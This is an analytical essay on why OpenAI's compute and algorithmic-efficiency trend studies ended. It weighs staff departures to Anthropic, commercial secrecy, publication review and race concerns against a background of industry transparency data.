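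Sevilla and colleagues prefer to see two trends. In their view, ordinary systems kept growing at about the same rate throughout, while in late 2015 a few rich companies began training much larger ones, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo, and the compute for these doubled only every ten months or so. They admit that they first picked out the large systems by eye and then found a statistical rule to match. On either view, AlphaGo Zero is a poor place to end a chart, because it was so large for its time that it made growth look faster in 2018 and slower when measured from it later. The GPT-3 comparison has the same weakness, though a 280-fold shortfall is too big to blame on one unusual system.

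A third OpenAI study would therefore have needed new thinking about which systems to compare, and its headline result would have been less striking. Hernandez, Clark and Sastry don't seem to have minded that their result was revised, since Sevilla and colleagues thank all three.

### The ageing of the ImageNet yardstick

The argument that the measurements had run their course is stronger for efficiency. Hernandez and Brown chose ImageNet partly because people still cared about it years after AlexNet, so there was a long trend to measure. But they named language modelling and game playing as the areas that attracted the most attention and investment, and didn't think image recognition was the most important area of AI in 2020.

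Hernandez and Brown wanted a task that was hard enough to prove a method worked at scale, had interested researchers for years, and had enough public code or published detail for an estimate. Language benchmarks tended not to last long enough. AI took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and seven years on ImageNet, but only nine months on GLUE, a set of language tests. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, it rises only about 1.5-fold in nine. Their measurements often changed by more than that when they smoothed the learning schedule, so they could hardly have found a trend over nine months.

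GPT-3 appeared within weeks of the tracker's launch and did not fit its tables, which covered images and translation. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict text of all kinds, so it made little sense to ask how much of its compute had gone into matching a translation system from 2014. The rule that image classifiers could train only on ImageNet also excluded the increasingly common networks trained on larger image collections. In 2023 Hernandez told Clearer Thinking that his estimate came from "the image world" and that people were now more interested in language.

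Progress in language models could still be measured, though. Hernandez and Brown had themselves suggested using scaling laws to compare old methods with new ones. This would have taken more compute than the ImageNet study, since training even the smallest GPT-3 model took 2.6 petaflop/s-days, about nine times as much as training all fifteen of Hernandez and Brown's networks once. But OpenAI had enough compute to do it. The four smallest GPT-3 models together took about 53 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5% of what the largest one used. There were also still efficiency gains to measure, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* was still tracking them in 2026.

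Another problem was that the tracker relied on volunteers who had little to gain. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that AI researchers mostly try to build the best-performing system, and that when they do work on efficiency, they usually want to make the finished model cheaper to run, not cheaper to train.

The measurement might have become less reliable anyway if it had caught on. Hernandez thought his figure might be more reliable because nobody had yet tried to improve it, and he mentioned Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. A public table of records encourages people to do that. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants in DawnBench, a contest to train image classifiers cheaply, cut the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a 184-fold saving. Hernandez and Brown themselves found only a tenfold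 saving in compute over about four years. Cheaper hardware and cloud services explain some of the difference, but much of it probably came from people trying to win.

DawnBench and Parameter Golf also show that volunteers will take part if the contest is attractive enough. For Parameter Golf, OpenAI gave entrants a working model to improve, the data, and the scripts for scoring the model.

### Reasons to publish anyway

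The break in the trend was itself a finding that people needed to hear about. Sevilla and colleagues mention a 2022 report in which Lohn and Musser still used the 3.4-month doubling time to project training costs, nearly two years after GPT-3. Lohn and Musser suspected that a slowdown had begun, but OpenAI could have told them so in 2020. Hernandez made a similar point about Moore's law, telling Koehler and colleagues that even if the rate falls, you want to know the new rate, or whether growth has stopped being exponential.

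A slowdown also would not have forced OpenAI to retract much, since the 2018 study had stopped short of making a forecast. Brockman's five-year forecast would have looked bad, but the case for giving academics more compute would still have held, since few universities could have trained GPT-3.

The team also seemed to expect more work. Hernandez said in May 2020 that Foresight was still hiring, which would be unlikely if the team considered its subject finished. But it would have needed engineers at least as much for its scaling research, so the hiring doesn't prove that anyone planned a third trend study. The efficiency post is better evidence of what the team wanted. There, OpenAI described whether AI has an algorithmic equivalent of Moore's law as a "highly interesting open question" that systematic measurement could answer.

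The ImageNet measurements may have run their course, which would plausibly explain why nobody kept adding to the tables. This explanation is much weaker for the compute chart, because an update would have taken little work and shown something new. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer systems to OpenAI's fifteen and, as Sevilla and colleagues report, found that compute had taken more than two years to double between 2018 and 2020.

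## The departure of the people who did the work

Updating the compute chart would have been easy, but someone at OpenAI had to want to do it. Seven people wrote the two main studies and the 2019 addendum. By the end of 2021, four of them had moved to Anthropic, including everyone who wrote the main studies.

### Who left, and when

Amodei was the most senior of them. He was OpenAI's vice president of research and set its research direction jointly with Sutskever when the company announced on 29 December 2020 that he was leaving after nearly five years. OpenAI said his new project would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". He was still Anthropic's chief executive in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

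Six days after OpenAI's announcement, Clark (2021) wrote in *Import AI 230*, an issue of his newsletter, that he had left to work on something new with some colleagues. He also said he would keep researching AI assessment.

The other dates are less exact. The Information's organisation chart *Anthropic* dates the departures of all seven co-founders to 2020. Contrary Research lists Brown as a founder, along with Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the Foresight team's research on scaling. Comments in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* also mention the departures of Brown, McCandlish and Tom Henighan, a research engineer on the team.

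Hernandez matters most here, but the date he left doesn't seem to be public. He was at OpenAI in May 2020, and in December 2021 he was an author of an Anthropic paper, "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment". His "Scaling Laws for Transfer" came out in February 2021, but he may have left by then. His three co-authors, Kaplan, McCandlish and Henighan, probably had, so at least some of the scaling research OpenAI published after the departures was probably by people who had already left.

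| Person | Part in the work | Left OpenAI | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-author of the compute study, head of research | End of 2020 | Anthropic, chief executive |
| Danny Hernandez | Co-author of both main studies | Between May 2020 and December 2021 | Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | Co-author of the efficiency study | 2020 | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Jack Clark | Co-author of the addendum, head of policy | By 4 January 2021 | Anthropic, co-founder |
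| Jared Kaplan | Foresight's scaling research | 2020 | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Sam McCandlish | Foresight's scaling research | 2020 | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Tom Henighan | Foresight research engineer | Around the end of 2020 | Anthropic |
| Girish Sastry | Co-author of the addendum | Later, date unclear | Independent research |

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the addendum's other two authors, stayed at OpenAI.

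### Why a few departures could be enough

The Foresight team was tiny. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that Henighan was the experimentalist among the team's three physicists. The two theorists were very probably Kaplan and McCandlish, who were lead authors on the team's two scaling papers. If so, all three physicists left at about the same time.

Hernandez was the only person who worked on both main studies. He had taken on the work himself; OpenAI had never advertised the job. His departure may therefore not have left a vacancy that a manager had to decide whether to fill.

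He would also have been hard to replace. He thought an AI lab was the best place to forecast AI because the scarcest resource in forecasting is experts' time, and a lab is full of experts. But they are busy, so the forecaster has to know enough about their field to ask questions they find worth answering. The research engineers Foresight wanted to hire in 2020 could have retrained old networks for another efficiency study, but they might not have thought of doing one.

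Hernandez also chose his topics in a personal way, and a research programme built like that can end without anyone cancelling it. He told Koehler and colleagues that he would start by forecasting whatever he really cared about, even if the question looked hopeless. He would then ask what the forecast depended on, and work on the part that was both informative and possible to measure.

By this logic, the third study would have been about data, the one driver of AI progress that the series hadn't covered. In the same interview, Hernandez called sample efficiency, or how few examples a system needs to learn something, one of the most interesting things to watch. Game-playing systems often needed about 10,000 lifetimes of play to reach a professional's level. He suggested measuring what AI could learn from as few examples as a person needs, and how quickly the number of examples needed for older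 problems was falling.

The second of these would have been a natural sequel to the efficiency study, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published it. "Scaling Laws for Transfer" is also about data but isn't a trend analysis, so Hernandez may have moved away from analyzing trends while he was still at OpenAI.

The analyses also lost their sponsor and their main user within a week. Amodei, the head of research, had co-written the compute study, so nobody had to persuade him that such work was worthwhile. Murati took over responsibility for research, and OpenAI said it was reorganising to integrate research, product and safety more closely. She described careful use of the models in products as a way of learning how to deploy them safely. Charting other companies' training runs doesn't fit easily into that plan. This is an inference from job titles and a press notice, though, and there is no sign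 that anyone proposed a third study to her.

### The tracker and GPT-3

The departures can't explain why OpenAI stopped updating the efficiency tracker. OpenAI last changed it on 1 June 2020, about seven months before it announced that Amodei was leaving. He may have decided to leave well before he told his colleagues in December, but nothing suggests that he had decided by June.

A better explanation for the lapse may be that the people were still at OpenAI but busy with other work. Seven of the eight people in the table, all but Hernandez, are among the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, and Brown is its lead author.

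But Brown was the tracker's contact for new benchmarks. The GPT-3 paper also came out in the same month as the efficiency study, so most of the GPT-3 research must have been finished before the tracker opened, and Brown had evidently found time for both.

The work that followed GPT-3 is more likely to have taken up people's time. OpenAI launched its commercial product within weeks. In October 2020, "Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling", by Henighan, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Amodei and others, extended the scaling results to images, video and mathematics.

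Research of this kind was worth much more to a lab than a history of the field. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, explain that a developer can use scaling laws to estimate what a model will cost and how well it will perform before paying to train it. A developer can also use them to check whether a new method still helps in a large model, or whether the effort would be better put into making the model bigger. A company about to spend millions on a training run therefore has a strong reason to assign its few physicists to scaling.

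This evidence is circumstantial, since nobody involved seems to have said that GPT-3 or its successors took time away from the tracker. The tracker should also have needed little attention if few people were sending in results. Lack of time better explains why OpenAI never added the extra benchmarks it had said it would consider.

### The people who stayed

Departures are a more plausible reason for the lack of a third study. Nobody would have expected one before about 2022, and by then the people who wrote the first two had left OpenAI. But three of the four people who wrote the 2019 addendum were still there, and they had already extended the compute chart.

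Sastry is the best evidence against this explanation. According to *Girish Sastry*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he was most recently on OpenAI's Policy Research team, where he worked on AI forecasting, compute governance and security policy. So OpenAI kept employing someone who had helped extend the chart, and had him work on closely related questions. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, was also interested in the subject. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* lists forecasting AI progress among the topics he wanted to research after leaving.

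OpenAI could also have hired replacements. It had found Hernandez through a series of conversations, and by 2021 it was much better known than when he joined. The efficiency study had needed only two people, a small commitment for a company training some of the world's largest models. If OpenAI's leaders had badly wanted another study, the departures might have delayed it by a year or two, but they would not have ended the series.

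The departures therefore seem to have mattered mostly because they removed the people who wanted the work done. Sastry knew how to count training compute, but he didn't run the research department. Brockman was senior enough and had used the compute figure in Congress, but he was running a company that now had customers.

### What moved to Anthropic

If losing these people was the main reason the series ended at OpenAI, it should have resumed wherever they went. At first, Anthropic seemed a likely place for that. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million of funding on 28 May, it listed "AI & Compute" among its team members' earlier research, alongside GPT-3 and scaling laws.

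Anthropic, however, planned to spend the money on building large AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on, and its announcement didn't mention measuring the field. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* quotes a job listing in which the company described itself as a single team working on "just a few large-scale research efforts". When Anthropic raised another $580 million, it summarised its work under much the same headings as its original plan.

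Clark pursued his interest in measurement partly through outside organisations. He sat on the steering committee of the AI Index, an annual report on the field, according to *Jack Clark*, a profile published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. In August 2021 he and Jess Whittlestone published a paper arguing that governments should monitor AI development.

The closest thing to a new trend analysis in Anthropic's first years appeared in the paper by Ganguli and colleagues in February 2022. Its 30 authors include everyone in the table except Sastry. Clark conceived the first drafts and wrote the paper with Deep Ganguli and Amodei, while Hernandez analysed how much compute academia and industry were using. OpenAI's former policy head, its former research leader and the person who had done its measurements were therefore working together again.

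The paper mainly argues that a large language model's overall performance is predictable but its specific abilities aren't. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80% of the time. The paper's new experiments are scaling research rather than trend analysis, because they test how the performance of Anthropic's own models changes with size on tasks such as predicting film ratings.

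Hernandez contributed a trend analysis. He started with the data behind OpenAI's 2018 chart and newer entries that Jaime Sevilla's group had collected. The team labelled each training run as academic or industrial, mainly by where the paper's first author worked. If the first author worked in both academia and industry, they counted the run as industrial, because in the team's experience such researchers preferred to use a company's computers. They found that the compute used by both groups rose exponentially, while academia's share of the most compute-intensive results fell sharply.

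The labelling rule could exaggerate that fall if more researchers took joint posts over the period. But the data also left out models that companies used in products such as search engines and self-driving cars, and including them would have raised industry's share. Ganguli and colleagues warned that the sample was incomplete and probably biased.

They also drew up a timeline of language models on the scale of GPT-3. About a year after GPT-3, developers in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Israel announced a burst of similar models. The largest had 530 billion parameters, while the largest free public model had 20 billion.

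They concluded from this gap, as the 2019 addendum had, that governments should help academics get more compute. Hernandez had likened compute to particle accelerators in 2020, and they now compared the costs. The Large Hadron Collider cost $5 billion to build, while training a leading language model cost between $1 million and $10 million, so public funders had often paid for much more expensive projects.

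The paper was therefore a partial continuation of the series at best. It reused OpenAI's data to answer a new question about the field, and its method and policy advice resembled those of the earlier analyses. But it didn't give the current growth rate of training compute, the obvious thing to update. Ganguli and colleagues wrote only that compute had risen more than 300,000-fold in a decade, a figure OpenAI had already reached in 2018, though GPT-3 alone had used about 670,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. They didn't remeasure algorithmic efficiency either.

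Anthropic was a young company with expensive models to build, so the fact that it didn't restart the series isn't strong evidence that the people had lost interest. According to the paper's list of contributions, most of them were doing other work instead. Brown led training infrastructure, McCandlish led model training, Kaplan wrote the software for the experiments and Henighan managed the computing cluster. Only Hernandez was measuring the field, and he no longer had to work out the compute of each new system himself, because Sevilla's group kept a public spreadsheet.

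## Commercial secrecy and publication review

A public spreadsheet of training runs can only include what labs disclose or what outsiders can work out, and the leading labs, including OpenAI, disclose much less now than they did in 2020. OpenAI began as a non-profit that gave its research away, but by the time anyone could have expected a third study, it was selling access to its models. Commercial secrecy is therefore an obvious possible cause. There is more written evidence for it than for most of the other proposed causes, but most of that evidence dates from well after the series ended.

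### What a trend study gives away

A chart of the largest training runs needs the newest ones to show whether growth has recently sped up or slowed down, which is what most readers want to know. If compute grows fivefold every year, a chart that ends a year early still has the right slope. But if OpenAI had kept GPT-3's training compute secret, a chart in 2020 that ended with AlphaGo Zero would still have shown compute doubling every 3.4 months, well after that had stopped being true.

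In 2018 OpenAI could draw such a chart mostly from other groups' papers. Once it was training some of the largest models itself, it had to publish figures for them or leave them off the chart.

Suppose it published them. A competitor can turn training compute into cost with two more numbers, the speed of a chip and the price of an hour on it. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 operations. On a chip that manages 28 trillion operations a second and rents for $1.50 an hour, that comes to:

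(3.14 × 10^23) / (2.8 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 3.1 million chip-hours ≈ $4.7 million

The speed and price are only illustrative, but the result is close to the $4.6 million estimate that Sevilla and colleagues cite. A competitor who also learned that the run took a month would know that OpenAI had more than 4,000 such chips running at once.

Efficiency is probably the more sensitive secret. A competitor with its own scaling laws can work out how much compute it would need to match a model's performance. If the answer is three times what OpenAI used, OpenAI has methods that save two-thirds of the compute. Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency doubled every 16 months for image classifiers, and at that rate a threefold lead equals about 25 months of progress. The competitor learns that the methods exist and roughly how much it should spend to find them, or to hire someone who knows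 them, even though it doesn't learn what they are.

Even a lab's estimates of other companies' models can leak information. The 33% chip utilisation that Amodei and Hernandez assumed in 2018 came from OpenAI's own experience, so anyone who read the appendix could see how well the company used its hardware. A very precise estimate of a competitor's model might also make readers suspect that OpenAI had learned something from people it had hired.

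A careful author could avoid disclosing most commercially sensitive information. The 2018 study's estimates were meant to be accurate only within a factor of two or three, so OpenAI could have rounded its own figures heavily without obscuring the trend. But a company has little commercial reason to take the trouble, because governments and academics get most of the benefit of a trend study, while the lab that publishes it bears any commercial harm from what it discloses.

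### From non-profit to product company

OpenAI promised in its early years to share its research, code and patents. According to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a newsletter's summary of press reporting, the company soon found that it needed much more money to keep pace with corporate rivals such as DeepMind. If the largest experiments cost about ten times more each year, as OpenAI's own compute study suggests, no group of donors could pay for them for long.

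In early 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and capped investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and in mid-2020 OpenAI began selling access to its models. A non-profit loses little when others copy its methods, but OpenAI now had investors with a direct interest in keeping competitors from copying its methods.

Outsiders had noticed a change by February 2020. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) drew on three days at OpenAI's office and nearly three dozen interviews to describe a company "obsessed with maintaining secrecy" and protecting its image. *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (The Next Web, 2020) pointed out that Hao did not dismiss OpenAI's humanitarian mission, and that some readers in the field thought her tone was harsher than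 her findings. OpenAI had also given a non-commercial reason for publishing less in its 2018 charter, which said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

Hao's article is good evidence that some people at OpenAI felt this pressure before the series ended. But within about three months of the article, OpenAI published the efficiency study, opened a public tracker and listed GPT-3's training compute in a table. Whatever else the company was keeping secret in early 2020, it was still disclosing compute totals.

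Hao returned to the subject in her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*. According to The Nation (2025), she interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees and used company memos and Slack messages, though OpenAI gave her little direct access. In *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'*, an interview with Hao for IBM, Brodsky traces OpenAI's move away from open research to early 2019 and reports the company's argument that disclosing too much would give away its competitive advantage.

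Hao also gave Brodsky the more practical reason that training datasets had grown too large for companies to check or describe in full. That may excuse some silence about data, but it doesn't apply to training compute, which is a single number that a lab has to plan for before it starts a large run.

### GPT-4

OpenAI first clearly refused to disclose a model's training compute in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also withheld the model's size, hardware, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. OpenAI didn't say how much each reason counted, so the evidence doesn't support attributing the decision to commerce alone or to safety alone.

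Because OpenAI withheld the listed details, readers could not count the operations used to train GPT-4 from its design and data or estimate them from its hardware, the two methods Amodei and Hernandez had used five years earlier.

OpenAI did publish a chart of GPT-4's error against training compute, but without units. It had trained smaller models in a similar way and fitted a scaling law to them:

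L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the model's error, C is training compute, and a, b and c are fitted constants, where c is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute. OpenAI measured C as a fraction of GPT-4's compute, so C is 1 for GPT-4. Changing the unit of compute changes a but not b or c, so readers can see how quickly error falls as compute grows without learning how much compute OpenAI used.

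*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*, which appeared the same month, tried to infer GPT-4's size from this chart by assuming that the model followed OpenAI's published scaling laws. A model of the inferred size would have needed about 28 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, 20 times the largest dataset anyone had reported, so the assumption was probably wrong. But the attempt shows why a cautious company might worry about releasing even partial figures.

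The same chart shows that OpenAI was still interested in forecasting. It used a form of scaling law from Henighan and colleagues' October 2020 paper to predict GPT-4's final error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, but it reported these results and said it hoped that registering such predictions before training would become a common goal.

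OpenAI also planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Details shared in confidence, however, can't be used to publish a trend line.

### Disclosure across the industry

OpenAI's competitors became secretive too, so it could not simply have charted their models and left out its own. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, nine of them about compute. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. OpenAI's score fell 14 points in a year, and among the six companies in all three editions, it dropped from second place in 2023 to one of the bottom two in 2025.

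The fall in the average exaggerates the change in behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter in 2025 and added new ones. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. At least one company clearly withdrew information, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave its training compute as 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024, about twice GPT-3's, but gave no figure in 2025.

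Commercial companies don't have to be this secretive. Several revealed their training compute for the first time in 2024, after the index team asked. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in 2025, the index's highest score ever. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on data, compute and the other resources that go into a model, possibly because business customers ask harder questions about what they are buying.

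Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which compete to build the most capable models, all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. This may help explain why the analyses didn't resume at Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did and somewhat more, but it too kept basic facts about its largest models private.

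Nobody seems to regularly publish the share of leading models with disclosed training compute. The nearest substitute is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which notes that developers of recent American models have not directly reported their compute. Exact counts do exist for training code. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without it, and only four with fully open-source code. In 2020, about as many models had open code as unreleased code.

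Trend analysis is still possible despite secrecy. Stanford HAI still charts training compute, using estimates from Epoch AI. When a developer gives no figure, Epoch AI uses largely the same two methods that OpenAI used in 2018. If neither works, it can estimate compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

Inferring compute from performance is reasonable for a compute chart but useless for an efficiency study, because the analyst has to assume how efficiently the developer used the compute, which is what the study is supposed to measure. Secrecy therefore makes a modern version of the 2020 study harder to produce than a modern version of the 2018 one.

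### Spies and locked doors

Fear of espionage gives a lab another reason to restrict information. *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* (Wilkins) cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had tightened its security after saying that Chinese competitors had targeted it. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, the company now keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet and lets employees see only the information they need.

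Hernandez had valued being able to question a lab's experts easily, and compartmentalizing information takes away much of that advantage. Someone in his old job might now struggle to find out how much compute OpenAI's largest run used, let alone get permission to publish it. But the compartments and fingerprint scanners came five years after the series ended, and they don't stop researchers from reading other labs' papers.

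### How publication review works

Publication review is a company's internal process for deciding what its researchers may publish. It can end a line of work even if nobody intends it to. A lawyer, a press officer and a security specialist might each have one small objection to a draft, and the author has to answer them all. If five reviewers each independently approved 80% of drafts, only about a third would get past all five. Researchers who expect this difficulty may choose another topic.

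OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its review rules, so this account of how review might work there is speculative. A study of AI trends would plausibly draw more objections than most papers because it touches on the company's costs, its competitors and the case for regulating it.

The most useful account from inside OpenAI comes from Miles Brundage, who left in October 2024 after more than six years. He had headed policy research and then led a team on "AGI readiness", or how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Brundage wrote that the constraints on publishing had "become too much". OpenAI had become very high-profile, he said, and it reviewed its outputs "from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he thought important.

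He thought it reasonable for companies to place some limits on publishing, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies. His complaint is more credible because he knew what the rules were for. But when he made it, he didn't name a paper that OpenAI had blocked or mention trend analyses. He also gave other reasons for leaving, including a wish to be less biased, and said it was hard to tell which mattered most.

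Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, described Brundage's complaint in stronger terms than Brundage had used, citing "increasingly restrictive limits" on his published research. Meyer also noted that Brundage's responsibilities had shrunk over the years, and speculated that he might have finally decided to leave because he lost his economic research team to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. OpenAI offered to support his independent work with funding, computing credits and early access to models, which a company trying to suppress AI policy research in general would be unlikely to do.

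OpenAI may have been more sensitive about comparisons with its competitors. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive, rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, over an AI safety paper she had co-written that implicitly criticised the company. Toner was not an employee and the paper was not a trend analysis, but the episode suggests that anyone at OpenAI who publicly ranked companies could expect trouble.

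Brundage's post also hints at a different reason for the lack of a third study. He recalled advising effective altruists "a few years ago" that forecasting when AI would gain certain abilities wasn't necessarily the best use of their time, because many of the right policies didn't depend on exact dates. He later changed his mind after concluding that most policymakers act only when something seems urgent. If he held the earlier view while he was running policy research, he was the person best placed to ask for another trend study but may not have seen much need for one, in which case there would have been no study for publication review to block.

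### The dispute over economic research

The most direct allegation that OpenAI held back research concerns its work on economics. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four sources, that the company had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, had left that September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member also left.

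OpenAI disputed this, saying it had only expanded what the economic research team covered. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) quotes part of OpenAI's reply. Both accounts could be accurate, because a team can take on new kinds of work while its managers grow more cautious about some of its existing work.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a study of AI's effect on jobs, a subject it had supposedly been avoiding. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. So OpenAI has no blanket rule against discussing job losses. But it filed the study under "Global Affairs", its name for its policy and government work, and wrote in one heading that early evidence "does not show a simple displacement pattern". The study therefore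 doesn't establish whether OpenAI's economists could publish a finding the company disliked.

A new trend analysis might face a similar problem whatever it found, since slow growth could worry investors and fast growth could encourage regulators. Cunningham, an economist who found OpenAI's publishing limits frustrating, has since moved to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. His work there is close to trend analysis. According to his staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*, it includes "time horizon" metrics, which track the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

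In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers said OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI also defended the firings as a response to a "breach of trust" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

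Korbak, Wang and Balesni said in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the norms for working with outside experts appeared to be shifting, which left their former colleagues unsure what was allowed. Whichever side is right about the dismissals, that uncertainty would make a trend study harder. The 2018 study checked most of its estimates with the people who built the systems, many of them at other companies. A researcher at OpenAI might now hesitate to contact them.

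### What the dates allow

| Date | Step towards secrecy | What OpenAI published next |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2019 | For-profit arm, then Microsoft's investment | Compute data back to 1959 (November 2019) |
| February 2020 | Hao reports a culture of secrecy | "AI and Efficiency" and GPT-3's training compute (May 2020) |
| Mid-2020 | Paid access to models | Scaling research (October 2020 and February 2021), but no trend analysis |
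| March 2023 | OpenAI withholds GPT-4's training compute | No trend analysis |

OpenAI turned commercial more than a year before the series ended. Both the addendum and the efficiency study came out after that, so having investors evidently wasn't enough to stop this kind of work. The launch of the paid product fits the dates better, since it came within weeks of the last change to the efficiency tracker. But none of the tracker's twelve entries was an OpenAI system, so a rule protecting OpenAI's own models would not have affected the tracker.

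The compute chart depended more on OpenAI's figures, though not at first. GPT-3's training compute was public, and Google published enough about PaLM in 2022 for others to include it in such a chart. Sevilla and colleagues built their much larger dataset that same year, largely from published papers. So for almost three years after June 2020, OpenAI could have updated its chart without revealing anything about an undisclosed model. It must have decided to withhold GPT-4's details before the GPT-4 report came out, so it may have become reluctant to update the chart during that time, but no public document shows when it made that decision.

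Secrecy becomes a much stronger explanation after March 2023. Outsiders can chart an estimate for GPT-4 and label it a guess, but readers would take any figure from OpenAI as a disclosure.

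## Worry about speeding up a race

Commercial secrecy protects a company from its competitors, but people who worry about AI's dangers have another reason not to publish, because publishing might speed up everyone's work. No public document appears to tie this worry to the end of OpenAI's trend analyses. It is still worth considering because OpenAI had said in writing that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, and the people who produced the analyses later worked at Anthropic, which adopted a similar policy.

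### How a chart could add to the pressure

In a race, several developers hurry to build powerful AI before the others and skimp on safety to save time. OpenAI raised this concern in its Charter, its April 2018 statement of principles. If a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

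A trend analysis could feed a race. A company sees that the record-setting systems use ten times more compute each year, concludes that compute produces the records, and buys more of it. Competitors notice and do the same. OpenAI made this reasoning easier in its 2018 study by writing that, within many areas, more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. It also pointed out that most neural-network computing went into running finished models, so companies could switch some of those chips to training. OpenAI wanted its readers to start work on safety and misuse early, but it couldn't show the chart only to people who would use it that way.

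In testimony to Congress in June 2018, Brockman cited the trend as a reason AGI could come sooner than people commonly expected. He said OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups that were building AI computers, most of them American, and spoke of an "incoming tsunami of compute". He said it seemed unwise to be too confident about whether this would be enough for AGI. He also warned that a military arms race towards AGI would pressure countries to deploy it before checking that it was safe.

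That September he gave a keynote, *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI* (Brockman, 2018), at an industry conference in San Francisco. According to the abstract, OpenAI's recent results came from combining simple ideas with large amounts of computation, in line with the 3.5-month doubling time. Intel, which sells processors, was one of the conference's two presenters.

Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that the trend's meaning for industry was clear. As a hypothetical example, he said the chief executive of Nvidia or another chip company could show investors the graph as evidence of demand.

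There is better evidence that the chart encouraged spending at OpenAI itself. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that in the mid-2010s some of the company's staff noticed that larger systems were consistently smarter, and suspected that compute mattered most. A graph then showed compute growing tenfold a year. In 2019 several of them made the idea precise by developing scaling laws, which helped justify training GPT-3. Hao gives the same order of events in *Empire of AI*, where she calls the compute trend "OpenAI's Law". The chart therefore contributed to the largest training run OpenAI had yet attempted, although the belief in scale predated the chart.

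A trend analysis can also discourage spending. Garfinkel had read the same chart as a sign that progress would soon slow. By mid-2020, OpenAI would have had to report in any update that growth in compute had fallen far behind the old trend. Anyone there who feared a race would have had a good reason to publish that finding.

### The Charter and GPT-2

In its Charter, OpenAI said it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", but that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The trend analyses came from a safety team and served the Policy team, so on a plain reading they belonged to the work that OpenAI meant to share more of. OpenAI published the first one a month after the Charter.

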